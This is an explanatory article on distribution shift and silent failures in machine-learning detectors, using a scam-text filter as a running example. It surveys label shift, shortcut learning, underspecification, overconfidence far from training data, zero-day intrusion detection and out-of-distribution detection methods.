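# Distributional shift and novel manipulation: how AI systems trained on past data can fail silently

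## What is a silent failure, and what does past accuracy promise?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it meets in use. It matters for every pattern-matching system, meaning one whose judgements rest on regularities learned from past examples, such as a spam filter, fraud detector, medical image classifier or chatbot. These systems work to the extent that the present resembles the past, and that resemblance is least dependable where someone gains by breaking it. Novel manipulation is deception or gaming of a kind absent from the examples a system learned from. It causes a silent failure when it gets through without changing any of the usual measurements.

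Econometricians were already correcting for unrepresentative samples in the 1970s. The concern entered AI safety in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. The paper lists five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems, and distribution shift is one of them. In its example, a cleaning robot trained on factory floors uses the same harsh materials in an office, and performs badly without detecting that it is doing so. The paper adds that a safety check that relies on machine learning may "fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data. The problem persists, and a 2025 survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, links particular causes of shift to particular safety problems.

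### A scam-message detector and its test score

US losses to scam texts rose from $86 million in 2020 to $470 million in 2024, according to official figures cited in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a phone company wants to keep such texts away from its customers. Staff collect last year's messages and label each one "scam" or "legitimate". A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The finished detector gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the company flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

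Before training, the staff set aside a random fifth of the labelled messages as a held-out set. The model is not trained on these messages, so it cannot do well on them by memorising answers. Suppose it gets 95% of them right.

That number means that if future messages are random draws from the same pool as last year's, the detector will get about 95% of them right too. With 1,000 held-out messages, the margin of error is plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this condition the closed-world assumption. Amodei and colleagues describe this arrangement as an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which a system need only perform well if training and test distributions are identical. No amount of held-out data from last year can confirm the assumption. A random split doesn't even test the detector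 forwards in time, since it can train on December's messages and be tested on January's.

Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over messages, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any one message or any rare kind of message. A type of scam that makes up 1% of traffic can get through every time and lower the detector's accuracy by only one percentage point. The average also combines two very different mistakes, missing a scam and flagging a legitimate message. Here are some invented counts for 10,000 texts, of which 500 are scams.

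| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Legitimate | 400 | 9,100 | 9,500 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The detector is right on 9,500 texts, so its accuracy is 95%. A detector that never flagged anything would also score 95%, so people who build detectors prefer other measures. Recall is the share of scams that the detector catches, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flags, 400 of 9,500, or 4.2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are scams, 400 of 800, or 50%.

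All three depend on where the company sets the threshold. Lowering it tends to raise both recall and the false-positive rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random scam higher than a random legitimate message, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two scams score 0.9 and 0.4 and two legitimate texts score 0.6 and 0.1, the detector correctly ranks three of the four pairs of a scam and a legitimate text, so the AUROC is 0.75. Like accuracy, the AUROC describes only the messages in the test.

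### How the messages can change

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the relationship between a message, X, and its correct label, Y, has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the correct answer for a given input, P(Y|X), does not. For example, if the phone company signs up thousands of teenagers, the texts it handles will contain much more slang, but anyone reading a particular text would still label it as before. Engineers often assume that a shift is of this kind because they can then re-weight old examples to match the new mix. Amodei and colleagues object that the assumption is untestable, because checking it requires correct labels for the new messages, which the company doesn't have.

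Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the examples within each class look the same as before. For instance, a gang might send ten times as many of its usual prize-draw texts, or stop sending them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% in January. They prove that under pure label shift, a fixed classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The classifier's output depends on the label only through the input, so if scams look as they did before, the detector will flag the same share of them. Precision, however, can change. If scams fall from 5% of traffic to 0.5%, the detector in the table catches 40 of 50 scams but still flags about 419 legitimate texts. Its precision falls from 50% to about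 9%, even though its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Under the definition in *Drift Happens* (2026), identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times. For example, last year a courier texted customers a link for paying a small customs fee. This year the courier has moved everything to its app and only scammers send that text, so the correct label for the same message has changed from legitimate to scam.

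*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were absent from training. For example, the company's detector might sort texts into prize scams, fake bank alerts and ordinary messages. If a stranger then sends a text posing as the customer's daughter with a new phone number, it belongs to none of these classes, but the detector still has to assign it to one.

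Real messages don't fit these categories neatly. If the detector's only classes are "scam" and "legitimate", the fake daughter's text is a new kind of scam, not a new class. It could even count as covariate shift, since a careful reader would have called it a scam last year too. But last year's data contained nothing like it, so the detector had no chance to learn the right label. Many novel manipulations are like this.

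Regularities also vary from place to place. Pritom and colleagues compared public collections of text messages and found web links in almost 86% of the messages in SmishTank, a site where users report suspected scams. In a Mozambican collection, none of the scam messages contained a link, and many gave a phone number instead. A detector that had learned to rely on links would do poorly on the Mozambican messages.

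### What happened to a real scam detector

Salman, Basta and colleagues (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, ran something close to the phone company's experiment. They trained five conventional spam detectors on a standard public collection of text messages from about 2011, which holds 4,827 legitimate messages and 747 spam messages. They tested each detector on a held-out fifth of the collection, and then on spam that people reported between 2020 and 2023. One detector, a support vector machine (a classic method that draws a boundary between two classes), had an accuracy of 99.73% on the held-out fifth and caught 98% of the spam in it. It caught only 7.2% of the recent spam, while its false-positive rate rose only from zero to 0.3%.

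The false-positive rate matters as much as the recall. Customers complain when a filter blocks their real messages, but this one had hardly begun to, so complaints were unlikely to reveal the failure. Accuracy would have been little help either. Salman, Basta and colleagues report that it fell to 53%, but their recent test set gave spam and legitimate messages equal weight. If 5% of texts were spam, the same recall and false-positive rate would give an accuracy of 95.1%.

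The two sets of messages are about a decade apart and also differ in where and how they were collected, so the fall can't be attributed to age alone or used to estimate the effect of a single year. The other four detectors also did badly, catching between 15% and 29% of the recent spam, although three of them have held-out figures identical to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. Mixtral, a large language model that Salman, Basta and colleagues trained further on the same old collection, caught 81.1%, and 92.8% once they added five recent spam examples to its instructions. The test was slightly different for Mixtral, though, because it came out in late 2023 and its general training text may already have covered scams of the period.

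Products on the market have a milder version of the gap. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) note in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* that published detectors have a reported recall above 99% with fewer than 1% false positives. They sent spam from a newly registered SIM card to three filtering apps, and ran messages through commercial filtering services and freely available models. Every system missed more than 5% of the spam, before the researchers disguised any of it.

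### When somebody chooses the shift

Unlike teenagers writing slang, scammers write their texts to get past the phone company's detector, which changes what we can infer from its average accuracy.

Suppose a scammer writes 100 versions of a text and sends each to a few phones he controls. The detector has a recall of 80%, so about 20 versions arrive. The next week he sends only those 20, a million times over. The detector's recall on his messages is now close to zero, although he has learned nothing about how it works. A marketing program that adjusts its wording to maximise replies can arrive at deceptive texts in the same way, without anyone choosing the texts or intending to deceive. This is called emergent manipulation, which nobody designs and which arises from optimisation or from many agents interacting.

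*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the general phenomenon by letting the data distribution depend on the deployed model. If θ is the model, D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once it is in use. People gaming a classifier are a special case. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also includes change that would have happened anyway. The data at time t follow the mixture (1 − α)D(θ) + αP, where P represents that change and α is its weight. Both α and P may vary over time.

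The distinction between induced and outside change does not exactly match the one between manipulation and innocence. An honest pharmacy may reword its reminders because the filter keeps blocking them, which is an induced change. A scammer may switch to tax refunds simply because it is tax season. Induced change is dangerous because selection like that in the example continues until it reaches one of the detector's weak spots, while ordinary change reaches them only by accident.

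### Loud and silent failures

A silent failure is an error that triggers no alarm, no low-confidence signal and no visible fall in the measures being watched. In a loud failure, the detector crashes, its measured precision drops, or it gives so many middling scores that doubtful messages pile up for human review. Companies are reasonably good at dealing with loud failures. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* presents silence as typical of machine learning, in contrast to ordinary software, which crashes. This contrast is a little too simple, since the same chapter describes a fault at Facebook that made valid files appear empty and silently dropped their contents from a database. Still, a classifier always returns an answer, in the same format whether it is right or wrong.

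In the table's example, the same 10,000 texts arrive as before, but a gang adds 500 scams of a new kind, and the detector confidently scores every one as legitimate. Recall falls from 80% to 40%, but the company still sees 800 flags, and its reviewers still find that half the flagged messages are scams. The held-out score also stays at 95%, because the held-out messages are from last year.

A company using a more sophisticated method might do worse. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the current share of scams from the rate of flags alone, provided that scams still look as they used to. Here scams have changed, so the method would put them at 4.5% of traffic, slightly below last year's share, even though the true share has nearly doubled to 9.5%.

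*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a failure as invisible to the set of measures an operator has in place if every measure stays within its normal range while the system is failing. By this definition, whether a failure is silent depends on what the operator measures as well as on the system. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if an available measure would have caught the failure but nobody had deployed it, and structural if no available signal could have caught it. The phone company's case is incidental, because staff could read a random sample of the messages that the detector passed.

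Nobody has a good way to count silent failures. Bajaj classified 36 public incidents and found that 19 had come to light only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This is one independent researcher's reading of a small sample, which includes only failures that somebody eventually found. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, reports that silent failures are scarce in bug trackers because most operators have no way to notice them. The true share could therefore well be higher than Bajaj's sample suggests.

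### Coping with change and noticing it

Amodei and colleagues want a system that meets new data to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) separates these two abilities, which people often confuse, using the example of a self-driving car trained on sunny roads. When it snows, the car should still recognise other cars. When a deer steps out, and the car's training included no category for deer, it should not classify the deer as a car. Researchers call the first ability out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation and the second OOD detection.

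A system can handle new inputs correctly without detecting that they are new, or detect that they are new without handling them correctly. The phone company's detector might catch a new parcel scam because it shares a suspicious link with older ones, without flagging it as new. A monitor might correctly report that January's texts differ from last year's but be no use in deciding which of them are scams. The two aims can also conflict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that engineers deliberately build models whose outputs stay the same when superficial features of the input change. This helps a model work in snow, but it also removes information that could be used to detect the snow.

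Some methods can detect unfamiliar inputs. This is especially appealing for catching manipulation, since nobody can label examples of a trick that nobody has seen yet. But an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily deceptive, and a phone company that blocked every unfamiliar text would mostly block harmless ones.

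## Why does a trained detector pass a new manipulation as normal?

A very small detector is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the phone company's detector uses only two facts about a text: the number of suspicious links in it, and whether it comes from a new account (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). Training on last year's messages has produced this formula:

z = −4 + 3 × (suspicious links) + 2 × (new account)

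The detector converts z into a scam probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a method called logistic regression. A z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a higher z gives a higher probability.

A familiar scam with two suspicious links from a new account gets z = −4 + 6 + 2 = 4, or 98%. Now suppose a scammer hijacks a years-old account and texts the owner's friends to ask for help with an urgent bill. The text has no links and the account isn't new, so z = −4, or 2%, the same as an ordinary text from that account.

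If 5% of last year's texts were scams, a detector with no information about a text would have to give it a score of 5%. This detector lowers the score to 2% because it treats the absence of the known signs as evidence that a text is not a scam. Last year that was correct. If the formula fits the data well, only about 2% of the texts that had no links and came from old accounts were scams. When scammers start to write texts without the known signs, the inference fails for all such texts at once.

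The scam and the ordinary text have identical inputs, so any formula gives them identical scores, whatever its weights. The company has to supply more information, such as the wording of the text, and get the detector to use it.

### What training rewards

Training typically starts with weights of zero and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, a weight changes in proportion to the sum, over all the training messages, of

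(label − predicted probability) × (value of the input)

where the label is 1 for a scam and 0 for a legitimate message. Suppose the company adds an input that equals 1 when a text asks the customer to read out a login code. If no text did this last year, the input is 0 for every training message, so the sum is 0 and the weight never moves. The new input may be the best possible sign of this year's scam, but the detector ignores it.

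A detector can also give too little weight to signs that did occur last year. Suppose many old scams contained both a suspicious link and a demand for secrecy. Once the weight on links is high, the predicted probability that these texts are scams is close to 1. The difference between label and prediction is then close to 0, so further training barely increases the weight on secrecy. If scammers later drop the links but still demand secrecy, the detector may pass their texts as normal.

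Large neural networks compute their own features from raw text or pixels, but they are trained with a similar error signal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of learning as picking any feature that reliably separates the classes in a given dataset, without learning what realistic examples look like.

### Cues that merely accompany the answer

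Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have given the right answers in training, and testing on held-out pictures from the same source can't reveal which rule the network learned.

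The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions.

Security detectors have similar problems. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) examined four models that separated malicious from harmless network traffic, and found that all four relied almost exclusively on a single field, the "time to live", which limits how many hops a packet can make. Nearly all the machines generating harmless traffic had the same value because of how the university had laid out its network. The researchers found a second apparent shortcut and changed their data collection to remove it, but they couldn't guarantee that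 no others remained. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites evidence that decision trees trained on other standard intrusion datasets relied on port numbers and subnets. Researchers have also found shortcuts in datasets of social media bots.

More data doesn't reliably solve this, since a very large dataset can have the same systematic bias as a small one. Geirhos and colleagues also give the example of networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Nobody in that example is trying to fool the network, but a scammer has every reason to drop a cue that gets his messages blocked. Cues that merely accompany a scam, such as a link, are usually the easiest for him to drop, while the lie is essential to it.

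### Equal scores, different detectors

Suppose that last year every text with a suspicious link came from a new account, and every text from a new account contained exactly one suspicious link. Then these two formulas give the same score to every message in the company's records:

- z = −4 + 8 × (suspicious links)
- z = −4 + 8 × (new account)

Both formulas give 98% to texts with the two signs and 2% to all others, so testing them on held-out texts from last year can't show which is better. If a scammer then sends a link from a hijacked old account, the first formula gives that text 98% and the second gives it 2%.

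D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had nearly identical accuracy, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

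The effect was much smaller for some changes. When D'Amour and colleagues altered the brightness of the photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Scale also helped. A larger model, first trained on about 300 million images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which was still several times its spread on ordinary photographs.

With underspecification, unlike shortcut learning, the training procedure might have returned a good model, but the company has no way of knowing whether it did. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) later introduced a test for underspecification, which deliberately trains several models that do similarly well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models the test finds, the less the training data determine how a model will treat unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that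 all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and that choosing between the models takes further information about the task, such as the fact that scammers can hijack old accounts in the example.

### Confidence about unfamiliar inputs

A detector can be highly confident about a message unlike any in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this can happen with ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network. A ReLU network consists of units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input.

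Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows without limit. The last step of the network converts these scores into probabilities, so the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. The only condition, which Hein and colleagues consider very weak, is that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way within the region.

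The phone company's formula behaves similarly. Each suspicious link adds 3 to z, however many there are already. If the company's own security team uses an old account to send a warning that lists ten scam sites, z is 26, and the scam probability is about five parts in a trillion below 100%. The formula gives this result even if no training message had more than two links.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise and then forced the result back into the valid range. Networks with ordinary training were still more than 95% confident in at least 98.7% of cases on all four image collections. Training the networks to be unsure about noise reduced that share to 3.4% or less on three of the collections and to about 50% on the fourth. This training helped much less with realistic images. A network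 trained on ten kinds of object averaged 76% confidence on pictures of other kinds of object from a similar collection, with or without the training.

In the later paper *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with various shifts and found that predictions often drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best guess possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in training. They argue that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed terms dominate the output. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about inputs of unlimited size. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

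When the classes are equally common, this drift makes the network less confident. But scams are rare. If 5% of the training messages were scams, the network defaults to a 5% scam probability for a strange message, and the detector lets it through.

Neither result is needed to explain the text about the urgent bill, because its values for the detector's two inputs put it in the middle of the ordinary mail. The next section covers tests of whether models can recognise unfamiliar inputs, which have to handle both cases that are far from the training data and cases like this one that fall within it.

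### Variants and new attacks

In *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning algorithms are good at recognising activity that resembles their training examples. But researchers were using them to find attacks unlike anything seen before. Sommer and Paxson expected the algorithms to be more useful for finding variants of known attacks.

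*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports an experiment that tests this quite directly. Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones. He included some truly unfamiliar attacks only to check whether the stand-in was realistic, and found that it wasn't.

Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of a standard collection of network traffic that included six families of attack, such as port scans and password guessing. He set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless traffic. All four caught at least 99.9% of held-out examples of the known families. Next he altered features of the attacks that an attacker could control, such as packet timing and size, by up to roughly a factor of two for a typical feature. Even under the most effective of these alterations, the detectors caught between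 90.9% and 99.7%. Finally, for each family in turn, he retrained the detectors without that family and tested them on it. Average detection fell to 76.2% for a random forest and 40.2% for XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and to 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks.

This supports Sommer and Paxson, although the random forest still caught about three quarters of the unfamiliar attacks, so learning is of some use against them. Zaro also cites earlier work in which detectors caught most unseen classes of attack but failed on those whose features differed markedly from the training attacks. Detection therefore depends on how much a new attack has in common with the old ones. Some of the removed families closely resembled ones that remained. For example, the collection has separate families for denial-of-service attacks from one machine and from many, so a detector that had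 never seen one had usually trained on the other.

The four detectors also scored almost the same on known attacks, so those scores couldn't have predicted that one would catch more than three times as many unfamiliar attacks as another. The gap between altered and unfamiliar attacks appeared again in a second collection of traffic, at 16 to 68 percentage points. Both collections are benchmarks, so these figures don't predict what a particular company would see.

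Zaro tried two detectors that learn only what harmless traffic looks like and flag everything else, but they didn't close the gap. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, explain that such detectors raise too many false alarms because they can't tell a new kind of harmless traffic from an attack. Their own method also models harmless traffic, but it uses known attacks as a contrast to learn which differences matter. It can then flag a message that doesn't look harmless, even if the message doesn't resemble a known attack. This raised the AUROC for unseen attacks by about 0.06 over earlier models, while the AUROC for known attacks hardly changed. This is progress, but Zaro points out that an AUROC can stay high while detection is poor at a threshold that a company could use.

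A trained detector also relies on new attacks looking new. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026), a survey of detectors for previously unknown attacks, finds this assumption throughout the research and argues that many detectors only pick up unusual behaviour. They would miss a new attack in which a hijacked account sends an ordinary-looking text, because nothing about the behaviour is unusual.

### Doesn't modern AI handle novelty?

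All of this may seem out of date, because the best current models clearly do more than "pattern-matching" if the term means only repeating what a system has seen. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, which had no existing proof to imitate.

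Manipulation detection lacks the step-by-step checker that mathematics has. One proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that the argument has no gaps. The kernel doesn't compare a proof with earlier proofs, so it checks strange arguments the same way as familiar ones. A failed attempt uses some computing time, and the model can try again. But whether a text about an urgent bill is a scam depends on who sent it and what they intend to do with the money, which no procedure can determine from the text alone.

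The reply is right about this difference, but it doesn't explain away what Claude did. A checker can reject bad proofs, but a person or model still has to come up with a good one. A model that can do this may well recognise some unfamiliar scams, for instance by working out what the sender stands to gain. This is consistent with the results in the previous section, where the language model Mixtral caught far more of the recent spam than the conventional detectors did.

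Some manipulation can also be checked. A friend who gets the text about the bill can phone the account's owner, and a bank can confirm whether it sent an alert. But these checks are slow, and nobody can carry them out for millions of texts a day. Lean still requires some human judgement, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. The certification quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers both the statement and the proof.

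The checker mainly helps by exposing mistakes. If the proof had contained a gap, the kernel would have rejected it. When a detector passes a scam, it returns a low score with no sign of an error. Proving a theorem about the primes also doesn't change them, whereas scammers change their texts once a detector starts to catch them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published ten days before the proof, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. These early results are about doing research, not detecting deception, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The proof fits their distinction, since a computer could verify it.

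Scam detection is only partly verifiable. Developers can measure how well a model sorts last year's labelled messages, so they should expect a lot of progress on that task. Messages from a new kind of scam haven't been labelled yet, so the same measurement isn't possible. A better model may catch more of these scams, but the company can't work out how many from the model's score on last year's messages.

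## Can a model recognise inputs unlike its training data?

A new scam might at least look unlike the millions of old messages the phone company has on file. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends on that difference. An OOD detector scores each new message by how unfamiliar it looks, and the company can hold back messages that score above a threshold until someone has read them.

Researchers test these detectors on a mixture of familiar inputs and inputs from a different source. They report the AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. They also set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, which we call the miss rate. A detector that guessed at random would have a miss rate of 95%.

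The results depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. Near OOD inputs resemble it, and far OOD inputs look nothing like it. For a classifier trained on photographs of certain dog breeds, a photograph of another breed is near and a handwritten digit is far. For the phone company, a fake bank alert with a new story is near, and a text in a language that none of its customers has used before is far.

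### Uncertainty about the label

The simplest detectors reuse the output of an existing classifier. Suppose the company's classifier sorts texts into prize scams, fake bank alerts and ordinary messages. For each class c it computes a number f_c, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the three logits into probabilities:

p_c = e^(f_c) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + e^(f_3))

The largest of the three probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline for OOD detection in 2016. If it is low, the probability is spread across the classes, and the detector treats the text as unfamiliar.

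Softmax throws away some information, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 give a maximum probability of 91%, and so do logits of 1, −2 and −2. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E = −log(e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + e^(f_3))

A higher energy counts as more unfamiliar. The logits 4, 1 and 1 have an energy of about −4.1, while 1, −2 and −2 have an energy of about −1.1, so the energy score separates two texts that get the same softmax probabilities. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes another refinement, ODIN, which nudges the input slightly in the direction given by the gradient of the softmax score, divides the logits by a large number such as 1,000, and then takes the maximum probability. The nudge tends to raise the score of familiar inputs more than that of unfamiliar ones.

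### Distance from familiar examples

Just before it computes the logits, a neural network represents its input as a long list of numbers, known as features. Other detectors measure how far these features lie from those of the training data. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose steps appear in Müller and Hein (2025), *Mahalanobis++*. For each class c, average the features of the training examples to get a centre μ_c. Then work out how much the features vary around their class centres, and how they vary together, which gives a covariance matrix Σ shared by all the classes. For a new input x with features φ(x), compute

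d_c = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

for every class. The smallest of these values is the OOD score.

The term Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in features that already vary widely among familiar inputs. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A difference of 2 from the centre on the first feature adds 2²/4 = 1 to a text's score, while the same difference on the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16. Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the closest training examples instead of to a centre.

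### Disagreement between models

D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a classifier can diverge on unfamiliar inputs. The company could therefore train ten copies and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a text is unfamiliar.

This gives a way to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If the ten classifiers give a text an average scam probability of 50%, each of them may have said 50%, or five may have said 0% and five 100%. Writing H for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the relationship is

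H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The left side is one bit in both cases. When each classifier assigns a probability of 50%, the whole bit comes from the individual predictions, so the text is ambiguous. It comes entirely from disagreement when the classifiers split five against five. Researchers call the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty. It measures uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it.

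### What these scores actually measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to this whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Softmax and energy scores reflect whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and distance scores reflect whether the features are unusual. The company wants to know whether a message comes from a different source than the training data, but a classifier trained only to separate familiar classes won't necessarily have learned how to tell.

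They illustrate this with a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance at detecting them, with an AUROC of 0.537. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and this one placed the dogs' features almost entirely among the cats'. A scam detector could confuse the fake daughter's text with real family messages in the same way.

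That network was small, but larger ones also missed many unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on three collections of other images. With the maximum softmax probability, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar. The average miss rate was also above 60% for the energy score and two similar scores.

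They found the same problem in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar text was 96.3%. The miss rate was 95% to 96% for sentences based on image captions, and 83% to 88% for material adapted from questions about Wikipedia. (The main text of the paper puts the Wikipedia figure above 92%, which doesn't match its table.) The caption result is less alarming than the miss rate suggests, since those sentences pose the same task with the same three labels and BART may have been confident because its answers were correct.

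A model can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones when they are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several of the dataset's 1,000 kinds of object, which makes a classifier unsure of the label. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) confirms that the maximum softmax probability has this weakness but shows that some methods avoid it. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.907 when distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had classified correctly, but 0.677 when the familiar ones were misclassified. GRAM, a method that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.897 in both comparisons. A classifier can therefore provide a signal of unfamiliarity that isn't simply its uncertainty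 about the label.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem a better score could fix. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance, and treated the remaining error (1 minus the AUROC) as irreducible. For a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was still over 5% when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. The figure isn't a strict limit, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, while the Mahalanobis distance draws curved ones. But it does suggest that the features lack some of the information needed to tell the two kinds of image apart.

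Much of the rest is present in the features but hard to find. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to measure, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. The phone company would need examples of the new scam to know which features to watch, and once it had those examples, it could train on them instead.

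They object to ensembles because disagreement between the models shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the models would all give the same answer, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with three classes of image, they modelled uncertainty about the last layer of a network. Detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was about as good as with a single model. This argument is convincing for a single layer. D'Amour and colleagues found that large networks are less tightly determined by their data, so some useful disagreement may remain in practice.

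### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

If a classifier has no reason to learn what unfamiliar inputs look like, the obvious remedy is to show it some. In outlier exposure, developers add a second set of inputs to the training data and train the model to be unsure about all of them:

loss = (average error on familiar inputs) + α × (average error on outliers)

The target for each outlier is an equal probability for every class, and α sets how much the outliers count.

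Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure helped the classifier detect most kinds of unfamiliar image, though not handwritten digits, which were very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the familiar classes, such as blurred photographs or photographs from another collection. The training had made the model unsure about a wide range of inputs, including many it could otherwise have classified. A phone company that used this method might get better at setting aside strange texts but worse at catching familiar scams reworded in new slang.

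Developers can instead add an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but was unreliable with hamsters and mice, which were closer to the familiar classes. An extra class therefore works when developers can roughly predict the new inputs. They sometimes can with scams, since many new scams borrow from old ones.

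### When foreign images look more likely

A generative model seems better suited to the task. Without using labels, it learns the density p(x), which is high where the training data are concentrated. In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested using such a model to catch low-density inputs, on which a classifier's answer would be unreliable.

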